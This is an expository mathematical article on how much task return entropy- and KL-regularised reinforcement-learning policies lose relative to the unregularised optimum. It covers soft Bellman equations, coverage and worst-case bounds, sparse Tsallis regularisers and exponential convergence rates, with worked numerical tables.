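# How far entropy- and KL-regularised policies fall short of the task optimum

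## The regularised objective and its optimum

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from rewards. At each step it observes a state, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the text of a conversation so far. It then takes an action, such as a motor command or the next word, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes near rewards count more than distant ones. The standard aim is a policy with the highest expected return, the task optimum π\*.

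Much of practical reinforcement learning instead maximises the return plus a bonus for acting randomly, or minus a penalty for moving away from some reference policy. The best policy under this altered objective usually has a lower task return than π\*. The gap depends on the size of the bonus or penalty, the task's rewards, and the reference policy. This comparison assumes the reward correctly measures the task; penalties that guard against a faulty reward are a separate subject.

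The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when π chooses the actions, and Q^π(s,a) is the expected return when the first action is a and π chooses the rest. The advantage of a, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is how much better or worse a is than what π does on average in s. V\* and Q\* are the values under the task optimum. The action gap Δ is the smallest return an agent can lose by taking one suboptimal action and acting optimally from then on.

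Bonus and penalty fit into a single formula, which Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, use for both:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

(Their version multiplies everything by 1 − γ, so that a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ). Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check for this factor.) Here π_ref is the reference policy and β > 0 is the penalty strength, which other papers write as τ, α, λ or 1/η and often call the temperature. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the sum over actions of π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if π takes an action that π_ref never takes. The regularised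 optimum, π_β, is the policy that maximises J_β.

The entropy bonus is the special case of KL regularisation in which the reference policy is uniform. The entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), is largest when all actions are equally likely. With k actions, the KL divergence from π to the uniform policy is log k − H(π). Subtracting β times this divergence from the objective therefore adds β H(π) and subtracts β log k, a constant that does not affect which policy is best.

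Practitioners accept the shortfall because randomness helps exploration and speeds the convergence of policy optimisation, as Müller and Cayci note, and because a strong KL penalty can stabilise training. In the experiments of *PrAg-PO* (2026), such a penalty delayed the collapse of long runs but clearly reduced accuracy. Practitioners who fine-tune a pretrained model also want to preserve its existing behaviour, which *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as a main purpose of penalising divergence from the pretrained policy.

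### One step

Suppose the task ends after a single action. Language-model training often has this form, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action. The regularised optimum is then

$$\pi_\beta(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward: r(a) = β log(π_β(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Now put this expression for r into the objective of an arbitrary policy π. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what remains is

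$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π_β. So π_β is the unique maximiser, and β log Z is the maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses that the argument uses only the fact that a KL divergence cannot be negative, and needs no calculus. The more common derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out line by line, uses a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. It shows that r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) is the same for every action at the optimum. The policy shifts probability toward a good action until the growing penalty β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) offsets the extra reward.

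The formula is an exponential tilt of the reference and has the same form as Bayes' rule with π_ref as the prior. Dymetman traces it through control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) and through Ziebart's maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (2010). In his account, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

For most purposes the odds between two actions are easier to think with than the probabilities, because Z drops out:

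$$\frac{\pi_\beta(a)}{\pi_\beta(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

### Many steps

Over many steps an action also determines where the agent ends up, so something that accounts for the future has to take the place of r(a). Let the soft value V_β(s) be the best achievable sum of future reward minus penalty from state s, and let Q_β(s,a) be the same sum once the agent has committed to a as its first action. In a task with a last step one can work backwards. The one-step formula gives the best policy at the last decision, and the maximum it attains, β log Z, becomes the value of arriving there, which feeds into the decision before it. Repeating this gives

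$$Q_\beta(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_\beta(s')\big]$$

$$V_\beta(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q_\beta(s,a)/\beta}$$

$$\pi_\beta(a|s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{(Q_\beta(s,a)-V_\beta(s))/\beta}$$

The first two lines together form the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum of Q\*(s,a) over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with a log-sum-exp, which is a smoothed maximum. The average over next states s′ stays outside the exponential because the policy determines the actions but not how the environment responds.

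Tasks that never end need a different argument. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, by Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, shows that applying the right-hand side of the equation to any two guesses at the value function shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated application therefore converges to a single solution. The policy built from that solution is the unique regularised optimum and is best from every starting state.

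*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) points out that exponentiating the ordinary Q\* instead of the soft values leaves out future KL penalties and does not, in general, solve the equation. The error can be large. Suppose an agent can go left, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or right, which leads to ten buttons that each give 0.9. There is no discounting, and the agent gets an entropy bonus with β = 0.1. Exponentiating the ordinary values, 1 and 0.9, would send it left 73% of the time. But choosing uniformly among the ten buttons adds a bonus of 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. This raises the soft value of going right to 1.13, so the regularised optimum goes left only 21% of the time.

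The same case shows that entropy bonuses and KL penalties are equivalent only under certain conditions. With a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, pressing the buttons at random incurs no penalty and earns no reward, so the value of going right is 0.9 and the agent again goes left 73% of the time. The constant log k leaves the optimal policy unchanged only when every state offers the same number of actions and all runs have the same length (or none of them ends). Otherwise, an entropy bonus also rewards the agent for reaching states with many actions and for prolonging the run.

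The equations simplify for plain text generation, where the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token (a word or piece of a word), so only the policy is random. Zhang shows that if the only reward R comes at the end, the soft value of a partial response is β log E[e^{R/β}], where the expectation is over the reference policy's completions. Multiplying the optimal token probabilities together then gives exactly the one-step formula for whole responses. With tools whose outputs are random, the token-by-token optimum can differ from that formula.

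### Three actions, and the scale of β

The table's example is a single decision among three actions, with rewards of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. The task optimum always picks A, and the action gap is 0.1. The upper half of the table uses a uniform reference, which is equivalent to an entropy bonus. In the lower half, the reference picks A only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between B and C.

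| Reference | β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.440 | 0.398 | 0.162 | 0.798 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.00003 | 0.973 |
| Uniform | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻⁴³ | 0.999995 |
| 1% on A | 1 | 0.016 | 0.700 | 0.285 | 0.645 |
| 1% on A | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.948 | 0.0001 | 0.905 |
| 1% on A | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.002 | below 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.9998 |

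At β = 0.1 the policy almost never picks C, but the reward gap between A and B does little to separate them because β is as large as the gap. Coverage, the probability the reference gives to the best action, therefore matters a good deal at this β. If the reference gives A 1%, the policy still picks B about 19 times in 20. Reducing β by another factor of ten, to 0.01, nearly eliminates the effect of this low coverage.

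Rewards enter the formula only as r/β. Multiplying every reward and β by ten therefore leaves π_β unchanged, so the rows for β = 0.1 are also the rows for β = 1 with rewards of 10, 9 and 0. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) concludes that the ratio of temperature to reward scale sets the extent of exploration. The experiments in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), a much-used entropy-bonus algorithm for simulated robots, support this. Reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning, and its best value differed between environments. To judge how strongly a penalty with β = 0.04 constrains the policy, one therefore needs to know the range of the rewards. In long tasks one also needs to know γ and the length of a run, because the effect of β depends on its size relative to differences in Q_β, which can add up over many steps.

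### Three measures of departure

Three different quantities could be called "the effect of regularisation", and they can differ by orders of magnitude. The first is the difference between the soft value and the true optimal value, V_β − V\*. The second is the return loss, which is the task return of π\* minus that of π_β, excluding bonus and penalty from both. The third is the distance between the two policies. The table below measures this distance by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn π_β into π\*. Its figures are for the three actions with the uniform reference.

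| β | Soft value − true value, entropy bonus | Soft value − true value, KL penalty | Return loss | Policy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.821 | −0.278 | 0.202 | 0.560 |
| 0.1 | +0.031 | −0.079 | 0.027 | 0.269 |
| 0.01 | +0.0000005 | −0.011 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |

The two columns of soft values belong to the same policy. The soft value lies above the true value if the regularisation is counted as a bonus and below it if it is counted as a penalty. With a KL penalty, the shortfall in soft value is never smaller than the return loss, because it is the sum of the return loss and the penalty. At β = 0.01, the shortfall is more than two thousand times larger than the return loss. Using it to estimate the return loss would suggest that the penalty reduces the return by about 1%, but the actual reduction is about five parts in a million.

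A policy's distance from the optimal policy can overstate or understate how much reward it loses. If B's reward were 0.9999 instead of 0.9, the policy at β = 0.1 would pick B almost half the time but lose less than 0.0001. Conversely, a policy that takes a fatal action 1% of the time is very close to a perfect one, yet it survives 100 steps with probability only 0.37. Müller and Cayci analyse policy distance and reward loss separately.

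Theoretical papers often measure how far a learning algorithm falls short of π_β under the regularised objective itself, which is different from return loss. Summing the identity from the one-step proof over time shows that this shortfall equals β times the discounted sum of KL divergences from the learner's policy to π_β, as *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states. A learner that has found π_β therefore has zero shortfall, however badly π_β does at the task. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that an algorithm with very low regret on the regularised objective might not be optimal on the ordinary one.

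Return loss is the number that matters to someone who wants the task done, and from here on "loss" without qualification means return loss.

### The two limits

As β grows without bound, e^{r/β} tends to 1 for every action, so π_β tends to the reference. In the example, the return tends to 0.633 with the uniform reference and 0.456 with the other.

As β shrinks to zero, the probability of choosing a suboptimal action goes to zero, and so does the loss, provided the reference gives every action some probability. If several actions tie for best, the reference determines how the policy divides probability among them. For an entropy bonus, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) describes the limit as approximately uniform over the best actions. That is right for a single decision, but over many steps Müller and Cayci's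 result is more exact. They show that the limit is the optimal policy nearest to the reference, counting the divergence in every state the policy goes on to visit. Suppose two first moves are both optimal, but all ten next actions are optimal after the first and only one in ten is after the second. With a uniform reference and no discounting, the limiting policy makes the first move ten times as often as the second, without any loss in reward.

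The proviso about the reference is necessary because if π_ref(a) = 0, then π_β(a) = 0 at every β, since any probability on a would make the penalty infinite. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) states that as β → 0, the soft equation becomes ordinary dynamic programming over only the tokens to which the reference gives positive probability. In the three-action example, if the reference never picks A, the policy converges to B as β → 0, which leaves a loss of 0.1. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses the most extreme case, a task with pass-or-fail reward on which the reference never passes. Every policy with a finite penalty then also fails, so moving away from the reference gains no reward, and the regularised optimum is the reference itself. An entropy bonus avoids this problem because the uniform policy gives every action positive probability.

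If π_ref gives an action zero probability, lowering β during training (annealing) cannot make that probability positive. Replacing the reference with a recent copy of the trained policy (a reference reset) cannot do so either, at least as long as each round ends at its exact optimum, because the copy is then π_β, which has the same support as π_ref.

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, since the function that produces their token probabilities is positive everywhere, but they do assign very small ones. Suppose the reference produces the one correct response once in a billion samples, and that this response earns 1 while all others earn 0. By the odds formula, π_β produces it half the time when β is about 0.048, which is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of a billion. That value is not extreme, but this calculation is for the exact optimum. A learner that starts from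 the reference and trains on its own samples would need about a billion of them, on average, to see the correct response once.

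## Bounds on the loss that hold for every task

Some limits on the return loss require no knowledge of the task, only the fact that π_β is best under the regularised objective. Let J(π) be the expected task return of a policy. Let D(π) be its accumulated divergence, meaning the expected sum, along runs of π, of the KL divergences from π to the reference, discounted like the rewards. The regularised objective is then J(π) − βD(π). Since π_β maximises it, π\* cannot score higher:

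$$J(\pi_\beta)-\beta D(\pi_\beta)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-\beta D(\pi^*).$$

Moving both returns to one side gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\beta)\;\le\;\beta\,\big[D(\pi^*)-D(\pi_\beta)\big],$$

and because a divergence is never negative,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\beta)\;\le\;\beta\,D(\pi^*).$$

The regularised optimum's return falls short of that of π\* by at most the reduction in penalty, which cannot exceed the whole penalty of π\*. If a task has several optimal policies, the bound holds for each, so one can use whichever is closest to the reference.

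The argument does not use the exponential formula for π_β, so it also covers a neural network that cannot represent every policy, provided that π_β means the best policy the network can represent and that π\* is among those it can represent. If training is imperfect and the learned policy falls short of the regularised optimum by ε, measured under the regularised objective, its loss is at most βD(π\*) + ε.

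### Entropy bonuses

With a uniform reference over |A| actions, the divergence at any one step is at most log|A|, which a policy reaches by always taking a single action. The discounts 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\beta)\;\le\;\frac{\beta\log|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the bound in this form for entropy bonuses. For a task of H steps without discounting, H replaces 1/(1 − γ) and the bound becomes βH log|A|. Theorists often use the bound to choose β for a given maximum loss. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, sets the entropy coefficient to ε/(H log|A|), which guarantees a loss of at most ε.

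Coefficients chosen this way tend to be small. If a task has 1,000 actions, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, its return cannot exceed 100, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1% of that maximum requires β ≤ 0.00145. Once β exceeds about 0.145, the bound is uninformative because it is larger than 100, which the loss cannot exceed anyway.

When an entropy bonus is not equivalent to a KL penalty, the comparison still works, but the quantity to bound is the entropy that π_β can collect over a run. In the earlier choice between going left and pressing one of ten buttons, the entropy-regularised policy at β = 0.1 makes the worse first move 79% of the time and loses 0.079. The KL bound for that task is 0.1 × log 2, or 0.069, because π\* makes a single choice between two actions. The loss exceeds this bound, which does not apply to the entropy bonus. The correct bound uses the eleven possible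 runs and is 0.1 × log 11, or 0.24.

### Coverage

When the reference is not uniform, the number of actions matters less than where the reference puts its probability. Consider a single decision in which the reference gives the set of optimal actions a total probability p. One optimal policy is the reference itself restricted to that set, with each probability divided by p. Its log-ratio to the reference is log(1/p) for every action it takes, so its divergence is exactly log(1/p) and

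$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\beta)\;\le\;\beta\log(1/p).$$

Over many steps, applying the same construction in each state bounds the loss by β times the expected discounted sum of log(1/p(s)) over the states visited, where p(s) is the probability that the reference policy assigns to optimal actions in s.

For plain text generation one can treat the whole response as one action, and p is then the probability that the reference writes an optimal response. This helps a great deal. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and the reference is right once in a hundred tries. A bound that counts actions, βH log|A|, gives about 11,500β. The coverage bound gives 4.6β. At β = 0.04 the former is 460, for a reward that cannot exceed 1, while the latter is 0.18. (The exact loss for a yes/no reward is far smaller still, and has a formula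 of its own.)

Nothing obliges one to compare π_β with an optimal policy. For any policy π at all,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\beta)\;\le\;\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big]+\beta D(\pi).$$

This version is useful when the reference rarely or never takes the best action. In the three-action example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and a reference that picks A 1% of the time, the coverage bound at β = 0.1 is 0.46. If the comparison policy is instead the reference restricted to A and B, whose return is 0.098 below the optimum and whose divergence from the reference is 0.68, the bound falls to 0.166. The actual loss is 0.095. No comparison policy can bring the bound below 0.165, because the smallest value of the right-hand side is the shortfall in soft value. With continuous actions, such as the torque on a motor, a policy that always takes one exact action has infinite divergence from a spread-out reference, so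 the comparison policy must also be slightly spread out.

### General regularisers and regularised values

Geist and colleagues prove a bound for a much larger family of penalties. In their framework the agent pays a cost Ω(π(·|s)) in each state, with the coefficient β already included in Ω. They require Ω to be strongly convex (curved enough that the best policy is unique) and to lie between two constants L and U. The regularised optimal value V_Ω then satisfies, in every state,

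$$V^*-\frac{U}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;V_\Omega\;\le\;V^*-\frac{L}{1-\gamma},$$

and the return loss is at most (U − L)/(1 − γ). The loss bound follows from the bounds on values. The regularised optimum's task value is at least V_Ω + L/(1 − γ), because its total cost is at least L/(1 − γ), and V_Ω is itself at least V\* − U/(1 − γ).

L and U also account for the signs in the earlier table of soft values. For an entropy bonus, L = −β log|A| and U = 0. For a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, L = 0 and U = β log|A|. The bound on the loss is the same in both cases because U − L is β log|A| in each.

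With a non-uniform reference the range can become very wide. The largest possible KL divergence is log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability that the reference gives to any action. Zhang proves the corresponding two-sided bound for tasks with at most H remaining steps and a reward only at the end:

$$V^*-\beta H\log(1/p_{\min})\;\le\;V_\beta\;\le\;V^*.$$

The lower bound follows from the same comparison, since the proof evaluates a deterministic optimal policy under the regularised objective. The result concerns soft values, but it also limits the return loss, because under a KL penalty that loss never exceeds the shortfall in soft value.

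Zhang uses the bound to show that the soft values converge to V\* as β → 0, and for that p_min only needs to be positive. The bound is a poor estimate of the loss, however. Any probability distribution over |A| actions has p_min ≤ 1/|A|, so the bound is never better than βH log|A|. It also gets worse when the reference gives a terrible action less probability, although that can only help the agent. The coverage bound avoids this problem because it depends only on the optimal actions.

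### How close the bounds come to the worst case

An upper bound that is linear in β might only reflect a crude proof. A simple bandit, meaning a task with a single decision among several arms, shows that the linear dependence is real. One arm is best, the other K − 1 arms are all worse by Δ, and the reference is uniform. By the odds formula, the loss is

$$\Delta\cdot\frac{(K-1)\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}}.$$

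This is small at both extremes. If Δ is tiny, the policy often picks a worse arm but pays little for it, and if Δ is many times β, the policy almost never picks one. To find the maximum in between, write x = Δ/β and set the derivative to zero. This gives (x − 1)eˣ = K − 1. The Lambert function W(y) is defined as the solution w of weʷ = y, so x = 1 + W((K − 1)/e). Putting that back into the loss leaves

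$$\max_\Delta\,(\text{loss})=\beta\,W\!\left(\frac{K-1}{e}\right).$$

| Arms K | Bound, log K (in units of β) | Largest loss (in units of β) | Gap Δ at which it occurs (in units of β) | Chance of a worse arm there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 22% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.10 | 2.10 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.42 | 5.42 | 82% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 8.39 | 9.39 | 89% |

For a single decision with a uniform reference, the bandit with equal inferior arms is the worst case. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to each arm's reward to zero shows that the loss is largest when every inferior arm falls short of the best by the same amount. If the reference assigns probability p to the optimal set, the same calculation gives a largest possible loss of βW((1 − p)/(ep)). For p = 1% that is 2.63β, compared with 4.61β from the coverage bound.

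So for every β there is a task on which the regularised optimum loses a fixed multiple of β. Knowing only the number of actions lets us tighten the constant in the bound, by a factor of about 2.5 for two actions and 1.6 for a thousand, but not replace β with β² or anything else that shrinks faster. The task has to change as β shrinks, because the Δ that causes this loss is proportional to β. On a fixed task with finitely many actions, all of which the reference covers, the loss eventually falls exponentially in 1/β.

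Long tasks can also come close to the bound βH log|A|. One example is a lock with a code of 100 binary digits, where the correct code earns the full reward and every other code earns Δ less. Without discounting, this is equivalent to a bandit with 2¹⁰⁰ arms. Its largest loss is about 64β, and the bound is 69β. A hundred separate two-armed bandits in a row, with the same number of steps and actions, can lose at most 28β. The lock can lose more because it has vastly more wrong codes, all equally bad, than any one of these bandits has wrong arms. So no bound of the form cβH log|A| with c < 1 holds for all H.

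### Sparse policies from Tsallis entropy

The factor log|A| comes from the particular regulariser. Ordinary entropy (often called Shannon entropy, to distinguish it from its relatives) is worth up to log|A| per step, and it keeps every action in play however bad. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, replace it with half of 1 − Σπ(a)², a special case of what physicists call Tsallis entropy. This bonus is also zero for a deterministic policy and largest for the uniform one, but its maximum is (|A| − 1)/(2|A|), which never reaches ½. With coefficient α, their bounds on the return loss are

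$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{|A|-1}{2|A|}\quad\text{(Tsallis)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\log|A|\quad\text{(Shannon)}.$$

The policy that maximises the Tsallis objective gives each action a probability of Q(s,a)/α minus a threshold common to all actions in that state, where Q includes future bonuses. If this difference is negative, the probability is zero. Equivalently, an action gets positive probability only if the amounts by which the Q-values of better actions exceed its own add up to less than α.

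In the three-action example with α = 1, C trails A by 1 and B by 0.9, a total of 1.9, so the policy never picks it. B trails A by only 0.1 and gets 45% of the probability, which leaves 55% for A and gives a loss of 0.045. With Shannon entropy and the same coefficient, the loss is 0.202. With α = 0.1, the policy never picks B either, so it is exactly optimal.

Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, work out which bonuses allow the optimal policy to give some actions zero probability. The agent receives a bonus λφ(π(a|s)) for each action it takes, where φ falls to zero as the probability rises to one. The result depends on the slope of xφ(x) at x = 0, which is the marginal bonus for raising an action's probability from zero. For Shannon entropy, φ(x) = −log x and the slope is infinite, so the optimal policy gives even the worst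 action some probability. If the slope is finite, a poor enough action gets zero probability. Li and colleagues list several such bonuses, including cos(πx/2) and e − eˣ, and show that adding any amount of Shannon entropy to one of them makes every probability positive again.

They also show that, if no two actions in a state have the same value, these bonuses remove every suboptimal action once λ falls below some positive threshold. The regularised optimum is then the task optimum, so the return loss is zero even though λ is positive. With Shannon entropy, the loss is above zero for every positive λ on any task where some action is suboptimal.

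Their error bound, λφ(1/|A|)/(1 − γ), is on the difference between the regularised and original optimal values. The comparison argument gives the same bound on the return loss, because a deterministic optimal policy collects no bonus and no policy can collect a total bonus above this bound. Setting φ(x) = −log x or φ(x) = (1 − x)/2 recovers the two bounds of Lee and colleagues. *Tsallis Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers the family of Tsallis entropies with any index q > 0. With a coefficient of 1 and q ≠ 1, the maximum bonus per step is (1 − |A|^{1−q})/(q − 1). As the number of actions grows, this maximum levels off if q > 1 and grows as a power of |A| if q < 1. With q = ½ and a thousand actions it is 61, compared with 6.9 for Shannon entropy.

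To test their two bounds, Lee and colleagues simulated a unicycle that has to reach one point while avoiding another, and divided its continuous controls into increasingly fine grids of actions. The loss under Shannon entropy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of actions, while the loss under the Tsallis bonus levelled off. Both losses always stayed below their bounds. In a version with 25 actions, the Tsallis policy used 24% of the available actions at α = 0.1 and 99% at α = 100.

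However, comparing the two bonuses at equal coefficients favours the Tsallis bonus. Each bound is the largest total bonus an agent can collect. With a coefficient of 1 and a thousand actions, the Shannon bonus can reach 6.9 per step, while the Tsallis bonus stays below 0.5. Much of the smaller error therefore comes from a weaker incentive. Raising α for the Tsallis bonus until the maximum bonuses match makes the two bounds identical.

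The exact worst cases still differ. For a single decision, the largest loss under the Tsallis bonus is α(K − 1)/(4K), half its bound, and it occurs when the worse arms all trail by α/2. After matching the maximum bonuses, this loss becomes ½β log K, where β is the Shannon coefficient. For a thousand arms that is 3.5β, somewhat below Shannon's 4.4β, but for two arms it is 0.35β, above Shannon's 0.28β. With a thousand arms, the matched Tsallis policy drops the worse arms only once they trail by about 13.8β, and at that gap the Shannon policy picks one of them only 0.1% of the time. Sparse policies still have an advantage where even a rare bad action is intolerable. During learning, however, an agent with a sparse policy that wrongly estimates an action's value as very low may stop trying it and never discover the mistake.

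### Loose bounds on ordinary tasks

All these bounds depend on the size of the regulariser but leave out most of the other factors that determine the loss on a given task. The three-action example shows how much those factors can matter. The table's worst-case column gives the largest loss that any rewards could produce with the same reference probability on the optimal action.

| Reference | β | Bound, β log(1/p) | Worst case for this p | Actual loss |
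|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.202 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.027 |
| Uniform | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.0046 | 0.000005 |
| 1% on A | 1 | 4.61 | 2.63 | 0.355 |
| 1% on A | 0.1 | 0.461 | 0.263 | 0.095 |
| 1% on A | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.0002 |

At β = 1 the bounds exceed 1, the largest loss these rewards allow. At β = 0.1 they are within a factor of five of the true loss. At β = 0.01 with the uniform reference, the bound is more than two thousand times too large. Using the exact worst case hardly helps, because the action gap of 0.1 is ten times β and the bound does not depend on the gap.

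The bound is loose mostly because the last step of the comparison proof discards D(π_β). For the uniform reference at β = 0.01, keeping that term gives a bound of 0.0000050, and the actual loss is 0.0000045. As β shrinks on a fixed task, π_β approaches the optimal policy nearest the reference and D(π_β) approaches that policy's divergence, so the tighter bound falls faster than β. But computing D(π_β) requires knowing π_β, and if π_β is known, its return can usually be measured directly.

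The factor 1/(1 − γ) can mislead in a similar way. If γ = 0.99 and only the first decision of a run affects the reward, the formula β log|A|/(1 − γ) still includes a hundred decisions' worth of divergence. An optimal policy could follow the reference exactly after the first step, so with a uniform reference its βD(π\*) is at most β log|A|, a hundred times less. Using this smaller bound requires knowing which decisions affect the reward, and replacing the bounds with sharper estimates generally requires the action gaps as well.

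## How fast the loss vanishes on a given task as the penalty weakens

The bounds proportional to β cover the worst task for each β. On one fixed task with finitely many actions, the loss follows a different curve. For the earlier bandit with only two arms and a uniform reference, the loss reduces to

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\beta)=\frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\Delta/\beta}}.$$

For Δ = 0.01 this gives:

| β | Δ/β | Chance of the worse arm | Loss | Linear bound, β log 2 |
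|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 49.8% | 0.00498 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.00475 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 26.9% | 0.00269 | 0.0069 |
| 0.002 | 5 | 0.67% | 0.000067 | 0.0014 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0045% | 0.00000045 | 0.00069 |

While β is much larger than Δ, the policy picks each arm about half the time, and lowering β barely reduces the loss. With Δ = 0.01, cutting β from 1 to 0.1 lowers the loss by less than 5%, while cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by a factor of about 5,900. The loss is not proportional to β over any range. For each Δ, the loss curve touches the two-arm worst-case line, 0.28β, only at β ≈ 0.78Δ and lies below it everywhere else.

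### The exponential rate

Müller and Cayci prove that the same exponential decay holds in every finite discounted task. They assume finitely many states and actions, a reference that gives every action positive probability, and that any policy with this property reaches every state. Their Δ is the action gap in ordinary return units, without the factor 1 − γ that they apply to returns. Write Δ_a(s) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a) for the return that action a loses in state s, so that Δ is the smallest positive Δ_a(s). For β ≤ 1,

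$$C_1\,\beta^{\gamma c}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}\;\le\;J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\beta)\;\le\;\frac{2\,r_{\max}\,e^{\Delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\beta^{-c}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

r_max is the largest reward in absolute value. The exponent c is the accumulated divergence D of the limiting optimal policy from the reference, maximised over starting states. With a uniform reference, c is at most log|A|/(1 − γ). C₁ depends on the task, including how often π_β visits states where it can make a mistake.

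(Two details differ from the printed theorem. Müller and Cayci define c for the task's own starting distribution, but their proof bounds the loss from each state separately, which requires the largest value. Their proof of the theorem also puts the γ in the upper bound instead of the lower one. The lemma behind it supports the placement above.)

The proof treats the regularised optima as points on a path. Let t = 1/β and let π_t be the regularised optimum for that β, so that the path starts at the reference when t = 0. From any state s, tV_β(s) is the maximum over policies of t times the return minus the accumulated divergence. The derivative of a maximum is the derivative of the objective with the maximiser held fixed, which here is the plain task return V^{π_t}(s). In the same way, the derivative of tQ_β(s,a) is Q^{π_t}(s,a). Since log π_t(a|s) equals log π_ref(a|s) + t(Q_β(s,a) − V_β(s)),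 subtracting one derivative from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(a|s)=Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)-V^{\pi_t}(s)=A^{\pi_t}(s,a).$$

This is also the equation of continuous-time natural policy gradient on the unregularised return. Natural policy gradient is a form of gradient ascent that measures step size by the KL divergence between policies. A learner that starts at the reference and follows this flow therefore passes through every regularised optimum in turn and reaches π_β at time 1/β. Optimisation researchers call such a curve a central path. Müller and Cayci derive this result with a more geometric argument, which also covers other regularisers.

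Along the path, the probability of each action grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its current advantage. If π_t were already optimal, that rate would be −Δ_a(s) for a suboptimal action and the decay would be exactly exponential. It is not yet optimal, but the linear bound limits the error: V\*(s) − V^{π_t}(s) ≤ c/t. Since Q^{π_t} never exceeds Q\*, it follows that

$$A^{\pi_t}(s,a)\;\le\;-\Delta_a(s)+\frac{c}{t}.$$

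Integrating from t = 1 gives

$$\pi_t(a|s)\;\le\;\pi_1(a|s)\;t^{\,c}\,e^{-\Delta_a(s)(t-1)}.$$

The c/t term becomes the polynomial factor t^c = β^{−c}. We turn probabilities into return using the standard identity that the loss of any policy is the expected discounted sum of Δ_a(s) over the actions it takes along its own runs. The lower bound follows from the corresponding reverse inequality. Müller and Cayci show that the visitation-weighted KL divergence from the limiting policy to π_β shrinks with the same exponent.

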